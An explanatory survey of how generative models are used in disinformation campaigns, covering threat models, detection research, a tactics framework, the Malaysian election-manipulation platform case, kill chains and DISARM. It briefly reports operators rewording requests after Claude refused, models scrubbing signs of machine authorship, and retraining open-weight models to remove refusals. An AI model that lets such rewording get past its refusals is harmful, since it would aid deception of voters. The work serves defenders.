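# Generative AI and disinformation: tactics, threat models and mitigations in security research

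## Disinformation, generative models and threat modelling

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread in order to deceive. People have spread it for millennia, but social networks made it cheap to reach millions of readers. Since about 2019, generative models, which are AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, have been able to create some of this content. Computer-security researchers who study such disinformation treat it much as they treat an attack on a network. They try to establish who the attacker is and what the attacker can do, then look for a point where a defender can intervene.

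### Misinformation, disinformation and influence operations

A falsehood is disinformation if the person spreading it knows it is false, and misinformation if they believe it. A writer who invents an article linking vaccines to autism, knowing the link is false, produces disinformation, while a parent who believes the article and forwards it spreads misinformation. *Tactics, Threats & Targets* (Mirza, Begum et al., 2023) makes the same distinction and defines a disinformation campaign as a coordinated effort to manipulate public opinion by producing or amplifying false information. A campaign can therefore rely heavily on sincere people once its organisers have found a claim those people are ready to believe.

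Wardle and Derakhshan (2017), in *Information disorder*, a study for the Council of Europe, use intent to harm as their test rather than intent to deceive. They also add a category, mal-information, for genuine information spread to hurt someone, such as a leaked private message. The two tests can give different results for a person who invents shocking stories purely to sell advertising beside them, since that person intends to deceive but may be indifferent to harm. Intent to deceive is probably the more useful test for security work, because a defender can often see deception, such as a forged byline or a copied newspaper site, but can rarely see a motive.

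An influence operation is a coordinated, covert or deceptive effort to sway an audience, and its content need not be false. In 2024, Meta and OpenAI disrupted one run by Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. According to NPR's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, the operation's fake accounts posed as Jewish students, African-Americans and concerned citizens, praised Israel's military and criticised the UN relief agency for Palestinian refugees. Praise for an army is an opinion that a fact-checker cannot correct, but the accounts misrepresented who was speaking.

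### What a generative model does

Developers build a generative model from layers of simple connected units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. During training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples, until the model has picked up the patterns in the data. For text, the pattern that matters is which word tends to come next. A language model treats a document as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and breaks its probability into steps:

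p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The software generates text by drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it and repeating. This basic procedure doesn't check the text against the world, so a model can write as fluently about an invented vaccine study as about a real one. Developers then train the model further, partly on human feedback, and one purpose of this training is to make it refuse harmful requests.

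How much those refusals matter depends on where the model runs. Most people use a model through an app or other software that sends their requests to the developer's computers. The developer can then filter inputs and outputs, keep records, close accounts and fix a fault for all users at once. With an open-weight model, users download the weights and run them on hardware they choose, where nobody else sees the requests. A user with some skill can retrain the model to remove the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Websites that host such models can take one down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real barrier for casual users, but this does little to stop someone who has already saved a copy.

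Keeping weights private also takes care. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). There are still good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can examine the model, small language communities can adapt it, and a hospital or newsroom can use it without sending private data to anyone. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Defenders therefore have to assume that a moderately capable adversary has a good model without safeguards.

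An AI agent is a generative model connected to tools, such as a web browser and a memory, so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. While a plain model drafts a post on request, an agent could also publish it, read the replies and adjust the next one. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) argue in *Industrialized Deception* that campaigns once limited by a shortage of people would, with agents, be limited by computing power instead. The argument is plausible, but its main evidence is a set of cooperating agents that other researchers built to investigate foreign manipulation. Loth and colleagues infer from the design that an attacker could build similar agents to carry out manipulation.

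### Threat modelling and its limits

Threat modelling means thinking through an attack before it happens. In *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) describe their version as a form of risk assessment that models both the attacking and defending sides. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by practitioners, reduces the process to four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do that well enough?

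Suppose a hospital wants to protect an asset, its patient records. The most likely adversary is a criminal gang whose goal is a ransom. Its resources are a few skilled people and some rented software, and its knowledge of the hospital comes from public web pages and perhaps an old list of passwords. It could attack at two points, a clerk's inbox or a server that nobody has updated. Countermeasures include staff training and a second login step for the inbox, and a maintenance schedule for the server. Writing this down keeps the hospital from preparing for every conceivable attacker at once. A foreign intelligence service would have more money and patience, and might get past measures that stop the gang.

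Much of this applies to disinformation, where, as Mirza and colleagues point out, a motivated agent also threatens a victim by digital means, often across a network. They interviewed 22 fact-checkers, researchers, platform staff and other specialists, and found that they often had no structured way to judge how serious a campaign was, and wanted one. There are few such specialists and a great deal of disinformation, so they must choose what to work on. Mirza and colleagues used the interviews to build a framework that sorts threats by actor, attack pattern, channel and target. All the interviewees worked in the Global North, so the results may fit other regions less well.

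Mazurczyk, Lee and Vlachos (2023), in *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of AI*, compare disinformation with spam email. Decades of research on filtering have reduced the amount of spam that reaches inboxes without eliminating it, and they think defenders should aim for a similar result with disinformation. They recommend layers of defence, so that disinformation that gets past the social network may still be blocked by the internet provider, flagged by a warning on the user's device or recognised by a reader who knows the tactic. Security teams also routinely exchange descriptions of attackers' methods in common formats. The framework in *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* (2025) extends that practice to disinformation.

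The analogy with computer security is weaker when it comes to defining the asset. A hospital can restore altered records from a backup, but an audience has no correct set of opinions to restore, and its members are entitled to change their minds. A propagandist also does not have to break in, because anyone can post on a social network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers do not agree on how to separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion. Rules that restrict manipulation are likely to restrict some legitimate persuasion too.

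Some critics reject the comparison more fundamentally. The Tech Policy Press essay *Information Integrity, Security Theater, and the Dirty Work of Democracy Online* disputes the assumption that disinformation spreads because individuals reason badly and that a short course can "patch" them like faulty software. It argues that people take up false stories because the stories offer meaning to those whom society has left isolated and poor. This objection applies to defences that train the audience, but much less to removing a network of fake accounts, which does not require knowing why anyone believed them.

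It is also hard to know whether a disinformation attack worked. Database theft often leaves traces in a log, and the data may turn up for sale, whereas a changed vote leaves no such trace and usually has many causes. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) cites various recent studies that did not confirm any uniform causal link between online media and major changes in attitudes or behaviour, but acknowledges that this research is limited in scope and hard to do well. Bambauer's *Information Hacking* similarly questions the common account of the 2016 US presidential election, arguing that commentators credited Russian disinformation with the result without establishing how large its effect was or whether anyone could repeat it. MediaWell's *Deconstructing the Disinformation War* argues that talk of an "information war" implies a control over persuasion that nobody has.

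So researchers seldom directly answer the last of the four questions, whether the defence was good enough. Instead, they measure how convincing a fake article looks, whether software can recognise it, and how far a post travels, which are easier to assess. The early studies of generative models all used such substitutes.

### From GPT-2 to the first takedowns, 2019–2024

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. The company feared that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts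 of Language Models* that the delay gave OpenAI time to study each version before releasing a stronger one.

Solaiman and colleagues also drew up a simple threat model with three tiers of adversary. These were curious or ideological people with little skill, people who could program well enough to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. They watched public forums where the lower two tiers gather and found some talk of misuse, which faded by mid-May, but almost no sign that anyone was acting on it. This was reassuring about amateurs but, as they admitted, provided very little evidence about state agencies, which do not plan on public forums. Keeping the language model secret was also becoming less useful, since a group of students had by then published a similar one.

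Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence reached nearly the opposite view on release that same year. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) explicitly borrowed threat modelling to set up a game between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary tries to generate false news stories that are viral or persuasive and that look real to readers and to software. The verifier tries to tell real stories from fake ones, with unlimited real news to learn from but only a few fakes from any given adversary. This imbalance mirrors the position of a platform, which collects an adversary's articles when it blocks a site but has none from the site that opens the next day.

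Grover, a model the size of GPT-2 trained on 120 gigabytes of news, was built to simulate an adversary who generates disinformation. It treats an article as a set of fields (website, date, authors, headline, body) and can fill in any of them from the others. Given a headline about vaccines and autism and the name of a newspaper, it writes the article in that newspaper's style. Paid raters scored propaganda and ordinary news by humans and by Grover, 100 articles of each kind, for trustworthiness on a three-point scale. Human-written propaganda averaged 2.19, and Grover's rewritten versions averaged 2.42. Grover wrote ordinary news less well than journalists did. These ratings measure whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is largely a question of style, and not whether the raters believed it.

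Trained on 5,000 Grover articles, the best existing detectors told machine-written articles from human ones 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of Grover adapted for detection managed 92%. Zellers and colleagues traced this to the way Grover picks words. To keep its text sensible, it discards the least likely tokens at every step and chooses among the rest, whereas human writers occasionally use unlikely words. If the generator keeps the tokens that make up a share *p* of the probability, the probability that a human text of *n* tokens uses only those is *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.9 and 100 tokens, that is about one chance in 38,000. A text with no unlikely words is therefore suspicious, and a detector that closely resembles the generator is well placed to identify it.

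Zellers and colleagues argued for publishing generators because defenders need them to detect the output. They thought withholding Grover would do little good, since an adversary could train an equivalent for about $25,000, plus $10,000 to gather the data. Their detection results have limits, however. With only 16 to 256 samples from the actual adversary, a detector did no better than guessing, and adding text from a weaker Grover raised its accuracy only to about 78%. A more basic problem is that the detector recognised machine-written text and treated it as false, although, as they noted, machines can write true news and people can write lies. They left other threat models for later work, including fake comments, fabricated video and genuine articles with a few altered sentences.

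OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, in 2020, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got early access to it. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) reports how well it helped with six propaganda tasks. GPT-3 excelled at writing varied short messages on one theme, did well at expanding a headline into a story, and did reasonably well at rewriting news from a new angle. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, though the researchers could not say how followers would respond. For messages aimed at particular groups or meant to change minds, they paired the model with a human who wrote the instructions and picked the best output. The share of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five messages produced this way. The survey was taken straight after reading, so it does not show a lasting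 change of opinion, but the pairing of human and model proved an accurate forecast of how propagandists would use these tools.

Using the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran a disinformation campaign around the 2016 US election, as its benchmark, CSET found that no autonomous system of the time could replace the whole organisation, according to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). CSET disagreed with Zellers and colleagues about defence. Because GPT-3's text was so hard to tell from human writing, CSET advised defenders to focus more on the fake accounts and other infrastructure that spread the messages, and less on who or what wrote them.

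ChatGPT brought generative language models to the general public in November 2022. On 30 May 2024, OpenAI reported that over the previous three months it had closed accounts belonging to five covert influence operations: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one run by the Israeli company Stoic. According to OODA Loop, social media researchers said this was the first time a major AI company had revealed how its own tools had been used for such deception. The operators had used the models to write comments and articles, translate text, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, and fix computer code. All of them mixed the output with text or memes from elsewhere, and some carelessly published the model's refusal messages.

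None of the five operations found much of an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) rates them on the Breakout Scale, which measures from 1 to 6 how far content spreads beyond an operation's own accounts. None scored above 2, meaning posts on several platforms but no uptake in real communities. The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught on its own service, so it would not include a group running an open-weight model. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigations, told NPR that the operators had new technology but still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". He also warned that operations that fail for years can suddenly break out when nobody is watching.

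## A threat model of actors, tactics, channels and targets

Nimmo's team described the five operations one by one. Defenders need a common set of terms to compare them with each other or with campaigns on other services. Mirza and colleagues proposed such a set at the 2023 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Their framework of actors, attack patterns, channels and targets covers whole campaigns, unlike the threat model of Zellers and colleagues.

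### How defenders work

The researchers held their 22 interviews over Zoom between July and November 2021, for 30 minutes to an hour each. The interviewees came from 19 organisations. The largest group was trust and safety staff, who enforce platforms' rules, and others included intelligence analysts and founders of AI companies. The researchers started with their own contacts and asked each interviewee to suggest more people. After 18 interviews, they were hearing the same themes again. Four researchers independently labelled passages in the transcripts, then compared labels and agreed on categories. Working defenders would recognise the resulting list of tactics, but it includes only those that someone happened to mention in a short interview.

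The interviewees' daily work consists of detection, analysis and mitigation. To detect campaigns, some watch accounts and hashtags they already associate with disinformation. Others look for anomalies, such as a topic that suddenly trends, or ask the public for tips. Analysis means working out where a claim came from, who is spreading it and how fast. One interviewee does this by joining online communities and studying them for six months or more.

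To mitigate disinformation, 16 of the 22 defenders report accounts or posts to a platform for removal. Platform staff also rewrite policies, and journalists publish fact-checks. Three defenders said they sometimes hold back to avoid publicising a rumour that might die out by itself, and two said they sometimes wait to see whether a small incident grows. One fact-checker described looking for a "tipping point", using signs such as whether the rumour has spread to another platform, whether an influencer has joined in and how long it has been circulating.

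Waiting does harm because the rest of the process is already slow. The founder of an AI company estimated that finding, checking and reporting a false story takes 12 to 24 hours or more. In autumn 2021, a fake press release announced that Walmart would accept the cryptocurrency Litecoin, and another interviewee said Litecoin's price rose 32% in 30 minutes.

### Actors, channels and audiences

The framework separates the sponsor, who orders a campaign and chooses its narrative, from the agents who spread it, who may be witting (aware of the campaign) or unwitting. In one Russian operation, the witting agents were the operators, who commissioned right-wing journalists for a fake news site aimed at Americans. The journalists were unwitting agents because they did not know who was behind it. A platform has little reason not to remove the operators' fake accounts, but the journalists are real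 people with their own opinions, and telling them who is paying may be a sufficient response.

Mirza and colleagues also sort actors by affiliation. Twelve interviewees regularly saw state actors, nine saw domestic political actors, eight saw individuals acting alone, seven saw ideological groups and five saw companies. Actors often have mixed motives. One researcher found people in anti-vaccine communities who were mainly there to sell things to believers. Actors use money to buy advertising, followers and hacked accounts, but interviewees also stressed the importance of committed people. One said that when a platform removes a network of far-right groups, its members can have new pages with hundreds or thousands of followers the next day. Generative models can reduce the need for money somewhat, but they probably reduce the need for committed people much less.

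All 22 interviewees had seen disinformation on social media. Half mentioned news media, ten mentioned messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and seven mentioned websites. The framework records the audience's demographic traits, digital literacy and local capacity for fact-checking. Fact-checking capacity depends partly on language. A researcher who works on Georgia complained that the available tools concentrate on widely spoken languages such as English, Russian and Chinese.

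### Fifteen tactics in six patterns

Mirza and colleagues group the tactics into six patterns. They class flooding and drowning as offensive, counterfeiting and infiltration as deceptive, and the other two as evasive.

| Pattern | Tactic | What the attacker does | Interviewees who named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | Bots | Runs automated accounts with little or no personality | 9 |
| | Cyborgs | Has a person take over an automated account when someone replies | 1 |
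| | Copypasta | Gets many people to paste the same text | 1 |
| Drown | Trolls | Provokes quarrels, often on both sides | 4 |
| | Hijacking | Takes over someone else's hashtag or cause | 2 |
| Counterfeit | Pseudoentities | Invents people, news outlets or think tanks | 10 |
| | Astroturfing | Fakes grassroots support or opposition | 3 |
| | Pseudocontent | Makes realistic false articles, images or video | 4 |
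| Infiltrate | Seed-invite-amplify | Plants a claim, invites users to add to it and spreads the results | 3 |
| | Mainstream | Gets politicians, celebrities or journalists to carry the message | 11 |
| Evade detection | Gaming heuristics | Words posts to get past simple filters | 3 |
| | Machine-learning poisoning | Corrupts the data from which a platform's filter learns | 1 |
| | Crowdsourcing | Pays real people to post | 2 |
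| Evade attribution | Proxy companies | Hides behind a chain of contractors | 1 |
| | Dark PR firms | Hires a firm that already has accounts and other infrastructure | 1 |

The counts reflect what interviewees brought up in open conversation, so they are a weak guide to how often attackers use each tactic. Five of the fifteen tactics were each mentioned by only one interviewee. Both tactics for evading attribution come from the same person, an intelligence analyst the paper calls Omar.

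### One campaign, coded twice

To demonstrate the framework, Mirza and colleagues applied it to six campaigns that other investigators had exposed. One, which they described in their conference talk, attacked the Belgian government's plan to limit the role of Chinese firms in its 5G network. In July 2017 "Noah", supposedly a best-selling author and journalist, opened a Twitter account, which retweeted technology news and gained more than 2,000 followers. In late 2020 several accounts that appeared to be based in Brussels began sharing articles against the plan. Noah wrote for a Brussels news site called dwire, and by mid-December the articles were circulating widely and Huawei's accounts had retweeted them.

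Noah was an invented person whose portrait came from a generative adversarial network, an early kind of image generator. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced his account to a cluster of 14 accounts with similar activity. Dwire was a fake outlet with a false address, and bots had boosted its articles.

In the paper, the researchers coded this campaign as bots, pseudoentities, astroturfing, proxy companies and mainstreaming. In the talk, they kept the first three, dropped the other two and added pseudocontent, crowdsourcing, PR firms and seed-invite-amplify, so the two versions share three of nine tactics. Some of the difference probably comes from overlapping definitions. An attempt to draw Huawei executives into the discussion, for example, could count as mainstreaming or as seed-invite-amplify. Outside analysts might well differ more, since they didn't design the categories.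 Mirza and colleagues report no test of whether two analysts code a campaign alike.

Neither the paper nor the talk names a sponsor, for lack of evidence. The paper still lists the affiliation as corporate, based on the campaign's patterns, but the slide for the talk adds a question mark. The question mark is justified because a company can benefit from a campaign it did not order.

### What generative models change

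Noah's portrait was an early use of generative AI, but the interviews ended a year before ChatGPT came out and barely cover language models. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) forecast that these models would improve the content of campaigns, lower their cost and lead more political actors to run them. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there. They spoke to defenders and, in India, also to influencers, political consultants and advertisers who make political content.

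Flooding used to be easy to spot because many accounts posted the same words. A language model can reword a message for every account at almost no cost. Daepp and colleagues call the result AIPasta, and an Indian influencer told them that the variety stops fact-checkers from noticing that someone has paid for the posts. They also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake AIPasta than copied text for a genuine consensus. A model can now also answer people who reply, which was the human's part of running a cyborg account. However, every message still needs an account to post it, and operators in India kept paying people to post because labour there is cheap. Platforms can also still look for bots using technical data that do not depend on the wording.

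Generative AI helps with drowning mainly by reducing the need for staff with language skills. The Internet Research Agency's trolls posed as Americans on both sides of arguments about Black Lives Matter, which required staff who could write like Americans. Ethan Tu, who founded the research organisation Taiwan AI Labs, grew suspicious of accounts that were arguing on a Taiwanese forum and in English in the United States at the same time. Tu reasoned that real Taiwanese users could not translate so fast and so well. A small team may now be able to stir up arguments in several countries at once, but it still needs something to argue about. When a mistranslated government alert in Taiwan reported a missile launch instead of a satellite flyover, AIPasta followed quickly, but the government's mistake had caused the confusion.

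Generative models can now write a fake newspaper's articles, which once required human writers, and create its reporters' biographies and portraits. Unlike a stolen photograph, a generated face has no earlier copy online for an image search to find. Daepp and colleagues found relatively little deceptive, hostile use of realistic fake video of real people, although it attracts the most concern, and cruder editing could often achieve realism already. Fabricated statements also still lack corroboration from other sources. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, recognised a video of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party as fake because a real statement of that kind would have made news worldwide.

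Infiltration probably gains the least from generative AI. One interviewee in the NDSS study traced a false claim from a single blog post in a small county to local Republican politicians, then to Newsmax, OAN and Fox News, and finally to the US president. A model could have written that blog post easily, but so could one person in an afternoon. Generative AI does give a small team the new ability to tailor a message to many narrow groups. Creators in India, for example, adapted videos to the caste and occupation of the viewers. People with large followings still decide whether to pass the message on, and some have reasons to refuse. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a social media marketing firm in India, told Daepp and colleagues that he would lose future work if he were caught in anything shady.

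Some of the clues that defenders relied on are disappearing. In Taiwan, mistakes in converting Simplified to Traditional Chinese characters long exposed foreign operations, and models make fewer of them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes operators who had the company's Claude models remove signs of machine writing from text the models had written. In the NDSS interviews, poisoning meant corrupting a platform's filter, but AI assistants are now also a target. Crowdsourcing has changed less. Rules against fake accounts do not catch real people, and Omar said they could be hired in India or the Philippines for a dollar a day, so replacing them with a model would save little.

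Sponsors who want to stay hidden can hire a firm with ready-made accounts. Omar described one that had worked for a customer in Spain and then reused the accounts on an Argentine audience. Reuse can be risky for customers. One person told Daepp and colleagues that she had hired an operation to post comments, then discovered that the same accounts had earlier supported the party she opposed. Models make it cheaper to give each customer fresh material. Anthropic found operations that kept their instructions in shared files, so the people producing content never had to know one another. Payments still connect the customer to the contractor, and Omar thought that a financial link was sometimes the only possible proof. Using a hosted model adds a new risk for the attacker, since the developer may see an operation while it is still being built.

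### The platform aimed at Malaysia

In a case labelled GTG-84005, Anthropic reported that it had closed an account used to build and run a commercial platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. The company said it had found clear links to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology firm in Istanbul, and that BBS sold access to the platform. BBS denies any "involvement, knowledge, or approval", according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). The firm says it is checking whether somebody, possibly a former associate, used its name or digital assets without its knowledge, and that it will file a criminal complaint against those responsible.

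The platform combined census and election data with millions of voter records to profile all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, looking for divisions over race, religion and royalty. It managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, prepared in advance to look real. Its dashboard let a user set how many artificial views a target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million on the prime minister's account. A fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, took articles from real Malaysian outlets, had Claude rewrite them and published them under invented bylines. It also ran stories from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media with their origin removed. The operators also produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Claude refused some of these requests, but the operators softened the wording and continued their work.

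The NDSS framework can hold most of this, as the following coding shows.

| Feature | Closest place in the framework | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever commissioned the work | Sponsor | Unknown |
| The platform's seller and operators | Witting agents, corporate affiliation; dark PR firm | Poor: one seller can serve many sponsors |
| About 1,000 fake accounts | Bots; gaming heuristics | Fair: more disguised than the framework's bots |
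| Artificial views | Astroturfing | Good |
| Malaysia Pulse and its reporters | Pseudoentities | Good |
| Rewritten news | Pseudocontent | Poor: the facts may be true |
| Fabricated dossiers | Pseudocontent | Good |
| Profiles of 222 constituencies | Target audience, demographic | Poor: no place for how attackers choose targets |
| X, YouTube and a website | Social media; websites | Good |

The seller is the hardest part to fit into the framework. In the framework, a sponsor hires a dark PR firm to avoid blame. In this case the seller is the central actor, and its customers could change. A defender who tracks each campaign separately might treat two customers' campaigns as unrelated and never look for the common seller.

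Rewritten news may not fit the definition of pseudocontent as realistic fake content, because an article copied from a real newspaper may still be accurate after rewriting. It misleads readers about who wrote it and where it came from, but a fact-checker who tests only its claims could find nothing wrong. The constituency profiles help an attacker decide what to say to whom. They are not content, and the framework's description of an audience leaves out that planning.

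The threat model also has no obvious place for Claude, which wrote articles but also built the targeting system and the software that ran the accounts. It seems odd to call a model a witting or an unwitting agent, so the best available heading is the actor's resources. An analyst would have to add a field to record which campaigns would suffer if a developer closed an account.

The sponsor's identity is still unknown. The request to inflate the prime minister's view counts suggests that the work might have helped him, but not that he ordered it or knew of it. Anthropic also found that the operator had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, though there is no evidence that it got one. The MCMC is now investigating the operation. On 23 November 2026, a deputy minister told parliament that the inquiry had made no further progress because Anthropic had not yet responded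 to its questions (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*).

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which cannot observe an operation once the content leaves Claude. The dashboard listed millions of artificial views or likes for one senior official's account, but these were the operator's own figures, which Anthropic could not verify. Anthropic also did not say when the operation began or how long it lasted, according to an AFP story in Tjekdet, *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026).

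### Where the framework falls short

The NDSS interviews cover only defenders, all based in the Global North. By contrast, many of the creators whom Daepp and colleagues met in India wanted to persuade people without deceiving them, and made their use of AI obvious. The political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav had an image of a candidate made deliberately cartoonish, and said that people who accept the message do not care whether the picture is real. Daepp and colleagues therefore sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal is flattering or hostile, and use "deepfake" only for the hidden and hostile kind. The NDSS framework reasonably excludes cartoons that deceive nobody, since they are not disinformation, but defenders who expect mostly deepfakes may prepare for the wrong thing.

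The Indian interviews also suggest that the threat model should include what holds an actor back. Creators feared defamation charges and the loss of a reputation built over years. These fears restrain local influencers and campaigns, but have little effect on foreign groups or on anyone who can discard an account and open another. Recording such constraints would help defenders choose a response. For example, a stricter Malaysian election law might deter a Malaysian consultant but do little to stop a supplier abroad. However, Daepp and colleagues interviewed creators only in India, and people who agree to discuss their work with researchers are probably more cautious than those who refuse.

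The framework lacks the severity measure that the interviewees wanted. In their talk, Mirza and colleagues proposed ranking campaigns by severity, on the model of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws, but they left the scoring itself to later work. Reach would be a poor basis because, as one interviewee noted, a threat to an official's life can be serious even if few people see it. The Malaysian platform would also be hard to score. Anthropic rated it only 2 on the Breakout Scale, but it covered every constituency in the country, so it would rank near the bottom by results and near the top by capability. Defenders probably need both scores, because the platform's next customer would have been buying its capability.

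A score would also need testing on far more than six chosen examples. *Elevating Cyber Threat Intelligence against Disinformation Campaigns with LLM-based Concept Extraction* (2025) reports that Gonzalez and colleagues validated DISINFOX, a tool that records incidents using the DISARM catalogue of tactics, on 118 real cases. This showed that analysts can store and share incidents in a standard form, but not that they would agree on how to code them.

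Mirza and colleagues expected software to do part of the coding, and listed published methods for detecting most of the tactics automatically. They listed none for crowdsourcing, proxy companies or dark PR firms. Detecting these requires human investigators and evidence from outside the platforms. As commercial suppliers like the one in the Malaysian case become more common, more of the work will require this kind of investigation.

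The framework also lists a campaign's tactics without ordering them. The operators of the Malaysian platform had to gather voter data before choosing targets, and prepare accounts before using them. Anthropic could interrupt that work because it saw the preparation, but a coded list of tactics does not show whether a dossier is still being drafted or already circulating. Kill chains do show this, because they divide an attack into stages.

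## Dividing a campaign into stages

A kill chain is useful to defenders because an attack normally depends on every stage, so blocking one may stop the rest. Researchers applying the idea to disinformation have divided campaigns into stages in several ways, depending largely on which defenders they wanted to help.

### What a propagandist needs from a language model

In October 2021, OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory held a two-day workshop with 30 specialists in AI and disinformation. Josh Goldstein and five colleagues built on the workshop in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (January 2023), which divides a campaign into four stages based on what a propagandist needs in order to use a language model. Somebody must have built a capable model (model design and construction), the propagandist must have access to it (model access), the output must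 reach people (content dissemination), and those people must be open to influence (belief formation).

Goldstein and colleagues assess each possible defence with four tests. Technical feasibility is whether engineers can build it. Social feasibility is whether the institutions responsible for it have the incentive and legal power to act, and whether one can act without the others. Downside risk covers harms such as censorship, and impact is how far the defence would reduce the threat if it worked. A defence that does well on one test often does badly on another. For example, nobody can delete all AI-written text from the internet, though doing so would have an enormous impact, and warning people that such text exists is easy but achieves much less.

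At the construction stage, developers could train models to keep more closely to the facts. Methods for this were already improving in 2023, but most developers would have to adopt them, because propagandists would otherwise choose another model. Even then, the impact would be limited, since a campaign can mislead people with a slanted selection of true statements. A more truthful model may also be more persuasive, and so more useful to a propagandist.

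At the access stage, developers could require customers to explain what they want a model for, and cut off those who use it for something else. OpenAI once did this, then switched to a faster, automated process. Goldstein and colleagues see a collective action problem, because the checks only work if nearly all developers keep them and each has a commercial reason to drop them. Restrictions are also much less effective once propagandists can download a good enough open-weight model, as many probably now can.

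Platforms could slow dissemination by requiring proof of personhood, such as a live video of the user, before an account may post. This would disrupt bots that publish a model's output with no human involved. However, a well-funded organisation can hire people to pass the test, and a fake account that passed might look more credible than before. Users with good reasons to stay anonymous would also lose some privacy. At the last stage, belief formation, schools and other institutions could run media literacy campaigns. These could help against propaganda of any origin, but they may also make people distrust accurate reporting.

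Goldstein and colleagues do not rank the defences, and they leave out measures that would change an attacker's intentions, such as threats of retaliation. Their stages also cover little of what happens between getting access to a model and publishing content made with it, when a campaign chooses its targets and sets up its accounts.

### DISARM and two simpler schemes

DISARM (Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management) covers this period in much more detail. According to CogSecCollab's *About the DISARM frameworks*, a working group of the Credibility Coalition began DISARM's catalogue of attackers' methods in December 2018. The UK-based DISARM Foundation now maintains the framework, which was originally called AMITT. It is modelled on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of cyberattacks, and also has several levels. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) counts sixteen tactics and more than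 a hundred techniques. In DISARM, a tactic is a broad step and a technique is a specific action, so its techniques are closer to what Mirza and colleagues call tactics.

The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Phases* groups the tactics into four phases. Plan means choosing an outcome and a way to reach it, and Prepare means assembling the people, channels and content. Execute runs from the first exposure to the wrap-up, and Assess means evaluating the results for use in future plans. The Malaysian platform fits these phases quite well. Its profiles of 222 constituencies, which had no proper place in the NDSS framework, belong in Plan. Making fake accounts look real would fall under Prepare, the artificial views under Execute, and the dashboard that counted them under Assess.

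To tag an incident, an analyst splits a written account of it into separate behaviours and matches each to a technique in DISARM Red, the attackers' catalogue. Each technique has a code, such as T0049 for flooding the information space. Software translates the tags into STIX, one of the common formats security teams share, where each technique becomes an "attack pattern", as *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* explains. Analysts in another country can then search for incidents that used the same techniques, even if they cannot read the original posts. However, DISARM, like the NDSS framework, has no standard measure of severity, a gap that *Elevating Cyber Threat Intelligence against Disinformation Campaigns with LLM-based Concept Extraction* criticises.

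The named adopters are mostly European. The DISARM Foundation lists the European Commission and the French government among the users that tag reports with Red. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, uses DISARM to record what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, reports that the EEAS draws on both Red and the defenders' catalogue, DISARM Blue. By June 2026 Blue contained more than 140 possible responses, each listed under the earliest stage at which a defender is likely to use it. This encourages defenders to consider acting before a campaign is public.

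Ben Nimmo and Eric Hutchins developed a shorter sequence, the Online Operations Kill Chain, at Meta. Its ten phases begin with acquiring assets, such as accounts, and end with enabling longevity, which means keeping the operation alive. Meta's researchers used it to analyse influence campaigns the company had removed from Facebook. Starting with assets probably suits a platform, which can often spot suspicious accounts before it knows their purpose. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) points out that this chain and DISARM both mainly describe what operators do and give little attention to how audiences respond.

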